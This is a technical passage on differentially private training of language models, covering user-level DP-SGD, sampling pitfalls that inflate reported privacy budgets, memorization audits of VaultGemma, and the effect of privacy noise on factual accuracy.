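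On BookSum, raising the privacy budget ε from 1 to 8 improves User-wise DP-SGD by only 0.27 points, and the score stays about 3 points worse than without noise. This is probably because the dataset covers only about 180 books. There must be enough noise to hide any one book's contribution, and averaging over so few books leaves much of that noise in place.

A larger pretrained model helped much more. With User-wise DP-SGD at ε = 1, GPT-2 medium reached 21.75 on BookSum and GPT-2 large reached 19.19, while GPT-2 small scored about 24 even without privacy. Much of that advantage probably comes from pretraining, which uses none of the privacy budget.

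### A theoretically optimal method that did not help

In theory, protecting each user should require less noise when users have many records. If everyone's records come from the same distribution, averaging m records per user shrinks the differences between users' gradients to about 1/√m of what they would be with one record each. Removing a user then changes the overall average less, so less noise can hide the change.

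Zhang co-wrote two papers on this effect. *On User-Level Private Convex Optimization* (Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues, 2023) shows that, for a well-behaved class of convex problems with n users and m records per user, deleting one user typically shifts the best parameters by only about 1/(n√m). The paper uses this result to build a private method that works even where the gradient changes abruptly, and the minimum number of users the method needs does not depend on the number of parameters. *User-Level Differential Privacy With Few Examples Per User* (Ghazi, Manurangsi and colleagues, 2023) proves a more general result: any record-level DP algorithm can be converted into a user-level one that needs roughly √m times fewer users for the same accuracy. With 16 records per user, that is about a quarter as many users, ignoring constants and logarithms. Both methods take too much computation for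 large models.

Asi and Liu (2023), in *User-level Differentially Private Stochastic Convex Optimization*, found an efficient method for convex problems with the best possible error. With p parameters and without constants and logarithms, the error is

(1/√m) · (1/√n + √p / (εn))

This is the record-level bound for n records, divided by √m. Each training step of their method runs as follows.

1. Average each user's gradients.
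2. Run a noisy test of whether most of these averages lie within a chosen distance τ of one another. If they don't, stop training.
3. Drop the users whose averages are far from most of the others.
4. Average the rest and add noise proportional to τ instead of the clipping limit C.

Liu also co-wrote the Chua paper, which tested the method's assumption on Enron and BookSum. In most settings, the method needed less noise than User-wise DP-SGD only if τ was below a tenth of C. In the actual data, τ was about equal to C, so the users' gradients would have to be about ten times closer together for the method to help. By the 1/√m rule, even ideal data would need around 100 records per user to bring them that close. The experiments used at most 50, and the median Enron sender has 2. Real users also write about different things in different styles, which keeps their gradients apart however many records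 they contribute.

### A larger study and a rule for choosing k

In concurrent work, Charles and colleagues, also mostly at Google, compared the same two methods on far more data. They used a 350-million-parameter model with Stack Overflow, which had about 136 million examples from 342,477 users, and CC-News, which had 708,241 articles from 8,759 websites. Each website counted as one user. They gave both methods the same amount of computation, measured in gradients per step.

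On Stack Overflow, User-wise DP-SGD did at least as well as Group Privacy in every setting. On CC-News, it did better in many settings but not all. Its advantage was largest when ε was small or the computing budget was large. Both methods outperformed the pretrained model without fine-tuning, so the private data was useful despite the noise. For CC-News, the team calculated ε as if the dataset had ten times as many users as it does, so those values apply to a hypothetical larger dataset.

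Charles and colleagues also offer ways to choose k without training many models. For Group Privacy, they recommend the median number of records per user, which was close to the best value on both of their datasets. This rule works less well on the Enron emails, where the median is 2, the worst of the three values that Chua and colleagues tried. Charles and colleagues caution that their rules may not suit every dataset. A trainer whose dataset has many users with few records should probably test a few values above the median, and count those tests toward the privacy budget if the tests use private data.

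With a fixed computing budget, sampling more users per step in User-wise DP-SGD means taking fewer records from each. The team starts with small numbers of both and estimates whether doubling the users or the records per user would reduce the noise more, relative to the gradient. They double whichever helps more and repeat until they reach the budget. On Stack Overflow at ε = 4, it was best to increase the number of users to 512 per step before taking a second record from anyone.

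In Google's later account of the work, *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy*, Ganesh and Charles (2025) also say that sampling users is usually better. But they list stronger privacy as an exception on CC-News, while the original paper reports that sampling users helps most when ε is small. The original paper is the better guide here because its results are more detailed.

Both research teams' ε values would be unsafe to quote for a real deployment, because the teams calculated them for batches drawn independently at random but trained on shuffled data, which can give weaker privacy.

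### Better public data and other privacy units

Since the choice of method matters so little, improvements may have to come from elsewhere. In *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning*, Chen, Afonja and colleagues (2026) looked for them in the public text used for pretraining. They trained a small model on each of 16 public text sources, then used some users' private emails to learn how much weight to give each source. This step learns only 16 numbers, so it can tolerate the noise added for privacy. They then pretrained GPT-2 medium on the weighted mixture and fine-tuned it on the remaining users' emails. No user's emails were used for both weighting and fine-tuning, so the overall privacy guarantee is as strong as the weaker of the two steps' guarantees.

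On Enron at user-level ε = 1, using the learned mixture instead of equal weights for all sources reduced perplexity from 19.88 to 16.78. Raising ε to 5 with equal weights reduced it only to 18.24. These scores are not comparable with those of Chua and colleagues, because the team used only the sent mail of 148 people. That choice avoids messages with several authors, which are hard to assign to one user.

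Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for its own answers, also requires choosing a privacy unit. In *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy*, Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026) protected each training problem together with its reference answer. Their model generated eight answers to every problem, and they clipped the combined gradient of all eight once, much as User-wise DP-SGD does with a user's records. At ε = 8, a 1.5-billion-parameter model kept 85% to 90% of the improvement that non-private training gave on two sets of mathematics problems. Because the privacy unit is a problem rather than a person, someone who contributed five problems would have a guarantee of only ε = 40 by the simple group privacy rule.

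The user-level experiments used only GPT-2 models and a 350-million-parameter model, which are tiny by current standards, and measured how well these models predict text, not whether their answers are true. Better prediction does not guarantee accuracy, as Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) show in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on Wikipedia articles, with each 512-token sequence as the privacy unit. On many science topics, the model trained at ε = 16 predicted text better (lower perplexity) than the one trained without privacy, yet its articles were less accurate on average.

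In an automated check of articles about recent AI systems, 37.7% of claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning and 31.6% after fine-tuning at ε = 8, compared with 32.9% for the original model. Private fine-tuning had therefore taught the model no measurable facts about these systems. User-level protection generally requires more noise than this, so a factual check is at least as necessary for a model that people will consult for information.

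## Checking a privacy guarantee against memorization

### From ε to the chance of copying

The definition of DP gives a direct limit on memorization. Take a text that occurs in one training record, and fix a prompt. Let q be the probability that a model trained without that record produces the text in reply. Since nothing done with a finished model weakens the guarantee, it covers the model's replies too. If S in the definition is the set of replies that contain the text, then for a model trained with the record

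Pr[the model produces the text] ≤ e^ε · q + δ

Suppose ε = 2 and q is one in a billion, the chance of guessing a random nine-digit number. Since e² is about 7.4, training on the record can raise the probability to about seven in a billion, plus δ. An attacker who tries a thousand times has a chance of only about seven in a million.

If k records contain the text, group privacy replaces ε with kε. The table ignores δ.

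| Records with the text | Largest increase (e^(2k)) | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 times | 7 in a billion |
| 2 | 55 times | 55 in a billion |
| 5 | 22,000 times | 22 in a million |
| 10 | 485 million times | 49% |
| 11 | 3.6 billion times | no limit |

At ten copies, the guarantee offers almost no protection. The true probability may be much lower, because the simple group rule is loose for DP-SGD.

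The limit also depends on q, which is high for predictable text such as a standard software licence. An auditor therefore needs to estimate q, ideally using models trained without the text, as in counterfactual memorization.

### Does the code match the calculation?

The bound holds only if the training code does what the privacy calculation assumes. The standard analysis of DP-SGD assumes Poisson sampling, which decides independently for every record and every step whether to include the record, so batch sizes vary. Training code often shuffles instead, putting the dataset in random order and cutting it into equal batches, so each record is used exactly once per pass.

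Most software shuffles the data, because Poisson sampling requires reading scattered records, which is slow for a large dataset, and produces batches of varying size, which are awkward for AI chips. But Poisson sampling is far easier to analyse, so developers often shuffle and report the ε for Poisson sampling, as Abadi and colleagues did in the paper that set out DP-SGD.

*How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, including Zhang, 2024) showed that this can understate ε severely. It compared the two methods for one pass of 10,000 steps, with δ set to one in a million.

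| Noise level σ | ε with Poisson sampling | ε with shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | below 1.96 | above 10.99 |
| 1.3 | below 0.031 | above 0.26 |

At σ = 0.5, a developer who reports ε = 2 actually has a guarantee no better than ε = 10.99. An outcome can become about 7 times as likely at ε = 2 and about 60,000 times as likely at ε = 10.99. Leaving the data in a fixed order would give almost the same ε as shuffling it.

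The weakness comes from the equal batch sizes. Suppose an attacker knows every record except one, and each known record contributes −1 to a sum. In batches of 100, every sum is −100 before noise, except in the batch with the unknown record. There the sum is −98 if the record contributes 1, and −99 if its place is empty. Either way, the attacker can use the other records to work out which batch to examine. Poisson sampling places each record independently, so the other records don't help the attacker find that batch.

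This attacker sees the noisy sum from every step, while most real attackers see only the finished model. But developers cannot claim a smaller ε for that reason without further assumptions about the training problem.

One of two fixes is to use Poisson sampling, which *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) made practical for large datasets. The method sets a maximum batch size, fills smaller batches with dummy records of zero weight and drops records from batches that are too large, with a small correction to the privacy calculation. At the same noise level, models trained this way performed about as well as models trained on shuffled data. When the privacy of both methods was properly accounted for, Poisson sampling did better at small ε.

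*Balls-and-Bins Sampling for DP-SGD* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) proposes the other fix, which assigns each record independently to one random batch per pass. This is almost as simple as shuffling, and in practical settings its ε is similar to or lower than that of Poisson sampling, although calculating that ε requires simulation.

Ertan and van Dijk (2026) report in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* that most implementations still shuffle the data but quote privacy figures calculated for Poisson sampling. They also prove that better sampling cannot replace noise. For one shuffled pass of 10,000 steps, a strong worst-case guarantee is impossible if the noise multiplier σ is below about 0.23. The same limit applies to Balls-and-Bins sampling and, up to a constant factor, to Poisson sampling. Judging a published ε requires knowing which sampling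 method the code used and which one the privacy calculation assumed.

### Same ε, different memorization

Even with correct code, ε is only an upper limit, and two models with the same ε can memorize very different amounts. Zhang and co-authors measured this difference in *Empirical Privacy Variance* (Hu, Wu et al., 2025). They fine-tuned GPT-2 models on Enron emails and Llama-2 models on TOFU, a set of invented author profiles, at five values of ε from 1 to 16. For each ε, they tried up to 60 combinations of batch size, number of steps and learning rate, adjusting the noise to keep ε fixed. They kept only models that achieved at least 90% of the best model's improvement in predicting text.

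For the emails, the secrets were details such as phone numbers, and one score compared a secret's length with that of the shortest prompt that produced it. For the profiles, the team asked the models which genre each author writes in. At ε = 8, some Llama-2 models with 7 billion parameters gave the right genre for more than 80% of the authors, while others showed very little memorization. The spread between models grew with ε, model size and dataset size.

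None of this violates the guarantee, which covered only single records. In the 80% case, the team had expanded the dataset fourfold with paraphrases, so an author's genre probably appeared in several records.

Tuning for accuracy can increase memorization. The usual advice for better accuracy at a fixed ε is to use larger batches, more steps and a higher learning rate, and each of these raised the memorization scores. The learning rate had the largest effect and batch size the smallest. Hu and colleagues suggest three rules for choosing between two configurations with the same ε:

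- If one has a lower batch size, number of steps or learning rate, and none of the three is higher, choose that one.
- If the learning rates are equal and so is batch size × steps, choose the larger batch with fewer steps.
- If batch size × steps × learning rate is equal, choose the lower learning rate.

A trainer would first decide how much accuracy the application needs, then apply the rules to the models that reach it. If several remain, the team recommends choosing the least accurate. In their tests, models chosen this way consistently memorized less than models chosen for the highest accuracy.

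The cause of the variation is unclear. Part of it may come from sampling, because the team shuffled the data but calculated ε as if they had used Poisson sampling. They consider this unimportant, since every model had the same calculated ε. But the difference in ε between shuffling and Poisson sampling depends on the noise level, which varied between configurations, so the true guarantees may have differed. The team also audited the models with planted records, but the estimates of ε had almost no correlation with memorization (−0.13), so a good audit result is weak evidence that a model has memorized little.

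Each final model needs its own leak test, because a clean result for one model trained at ε = 4 does not show that another trained at ε = 4, or even at ε = 2, would also pass.

Other tests of private fine-tuning gave more reassuring results. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in fine-tuning data, each between 1 and 50 times. Without differential privacy, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B reproduced at least half of the items that occurred ten times. Clipping gradients without adding noise raised the number of copies needed to reach that rate to 50 for Llama and 20 for Gemma. With DP-SGD at ε = 5, none of the four models tested reproduced any of the items, even those planted 50 times.

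The simple group rule gives no limit for 50 copies, so the actual protection was much stronger than the rule guarantees. In *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?*, Du, Liu and Cao (2025) likewise found that even a large ε sharply reduced GPT-2's memorization of a repeated planted sentence. However, Noor and colleagues used one low learning rate and three passes throughout their main comparison, and Hu and colleagues' results suggest that more aggressive training could leak more.

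### VaultGemma and its scaling laws

Private fine-tuning does not protect the text used for pretraining. VaultGemma, which Google released in September 2025, was then the largest open language model trained with differential privacy from the start. Zhang was one of its three technical leads.

Its design relied on scaling laws, which predict the error of a large training run from smaller ones. For McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, the central quantity is the noise left in the average gradient of a batch of B records:

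noise-batch ratio = σC / B

A larger batch reduces the effect of the noise, but it also makes each record more likely to be in the batch. Keeping ε fixed therefore eventually requires more noise, which shrinks the benefit. The team, which again included Zhang, trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at 18 noise levels, then fitted the error as a function of model size, number of steps and the noise-batch ratio.

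In these results, private training works best with much smaller models and much larger batches than ordinary training. With 10²² arithmetic operations, the best size is about 100 million parameters with privacy and about 10 billion without. More computing power also helps little past a certain point, which is about 10²⁰ operations and a model of 114 million parameters for data from 100 million people and ε = 1. Further improvement takes more data or a larger ε.

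VaultGemma has 1 billion parameters. According to its technical report, *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), each of its 100,000 training steps used about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. That is roughly 53,000 training tokens per parameter, compared with 20 under a well-known rule for training without privacy. The final error was within 1% of the scaling-law prediction.

The guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1×10⁻¹⁰ for one sequence, calculated for the padded form of Poisson sampling that the team actually used. Three details limit what it covers:

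- **Repeated documents:** The same document could enter the data up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate item. With seven copies, the simple group rule lets a one-in-a-billion text reach a probability of about 0.12%.
- **People:** Someone mentioned in many sequences has no single guarantee covering all of them. Sinha and McKenna (2025), in Google's announcement *VaultGemma*, say that user-level DP would be better where data can be matched to users.
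- **The size of δ:** The data contained 13 trillion tokens, or about 13 billion sequences, so δ is slightly above 1/n, not far below it as is usually advised.

Outsiders cannot fully recheck the calculation. Dreben (2026) notes in the blog post *Two numbers from VaultGemma* that Google has not published the clipping limit, the sampling rate or the version of its accounting software.

The cost in ability is large. The table gives percentage scores on four standard tests.

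| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 68.00 | 77.37 | 70.51 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

Google describes VaultGemma as comparable to nonprivate models from about five years earlier, although GPT-2 scores almost 9 points higher on HellaSwag. The gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 is not due only to private training, because VaultGemma also uses the older Gemma 2 design and training data.

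### Zero memorization, or 7.6%

To test for memorization, the VaultGemma team sampled about a million sequences from the training data, gave the model 50 tokens of each, and compared its continuation with the next 50. No continuation matched the original exactly or came within 10% of it. Every earlier Gemma model in the comparison had a detectable rate of memorization. Finding none in a million sequences implies a rate below about 3 in a million for text sampled this way, but the sample may include little of the heavily repeated text that models memorize most.

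In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi (2026) tested repeated text instead. They used 14,460 sequences that each occur at least five times in the Pile, always with the same continuation. The table shows how many of these the models completed on the first attempt.

| Model | Exact | Within 10% |
|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6% | 12.7% |
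| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.7% | 18.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% | 17.1% |

With five attempts per sequence, VaultGemma's exact memorization rate rose to 9.8%. Both this result and Google's result of zero can be correct, and neither contradicts the privacy guarantee, because the guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate items.

It is less clear how much of the 7.6% is memorization. Diwan and colleagues had no access to VaultGemma's training data, so they could not tell whether or how often it contained these sequences. They also had no model trained without those sequences to estimate q. A rate of several percent need not all come from memorization. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the prompts that Carlini and colleagues drew from the Pile, though their sample was different. But some of VaultGemma's completions almost certainly do come from memorization, because in one case it completed a hash, a string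 of characters whose second half nobody can predict from the first.

The study does not isolate the effect of private training on memorization. Gemma 2 2B was trained on the same data mixture but has about twice as many parameters as the private model, and larger models memorize more. Llama-3.2-1B is closer in size but was trained on different data. The team also ran 200 simple prompts for personal details, and two replies matched real people's public information. The team does not treat these matches as proof of memorization.

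A better test would use Google's own records to sort training sequences by number of copies, then compare VaultGemma with a non-private model of the same size and design. Dreben proposes that developers also commit to specific memorization tests before seeing the results, so that a later dispute does not depend on the choice of test.

### Fewer correct facts

DP applies the same bound to secrets and useful facts. If only one sequence contains a fact, the bound keeps a model from revealing it to ordinary users as well as attackers. In their 2026 study, Ramesh and colleagues also ran their automated fact check on articles written by VaultGemma and by ordinary models. The table gives the percentage of correct claims.

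| Topics | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 2 2B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 43.2 | 51.9 | 49.4 | 27.7 |
| Science | 39.5 | 50.4 | 50.3 | 39.1 |
| Random Wikipedia articles | 22.0 | 26.6 | 28.7 | 17.6 |

On science topics, VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2 XL, which dates from 2019, before any of those articles existed. Its worse performance than the Gemma models could have causes other than privacy, since Gemma 2 2B is larger and Gemma 3 1B has a newer design and training recipe. A weaker model will also make more factual errors, whatever made it weaker.

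The GPT-J experiment described earlier is better evidence, because it compared the same model with and without privacy. Five graduate students checked a sample of the articles on AI. Among the sampled articles that the automated checker had rated at least half correct, the average truth score was 0.51 without privacy and 0.43 at ε = 16. The private models also spread their probability over more possible next tokens, which makes wrong words more likely.

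Repeating a fact helps a model learn it despite the noise, but perhaps not enough. The team trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places, for 15 passes through the data. Without noise, the pretrained model learned facts that occurred once per pass. At ε = 30 it needed 60 occurrences per pass, and at ε = 13 or below it learned none even with 60. These thresholds do not carry over to large training runs, where much bigger batches dilute the noise. VaultGemma answers 11% of trivia questions at ε = 2, so it has evidently learned some facts.

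Private fine-tuning did not significantly damage what GPT-J had learned in ordinary pretraining. A developer can therefore pretrain on public text without DP and use DP only for the sensitive data, but the public text then has no privacy guarantee.
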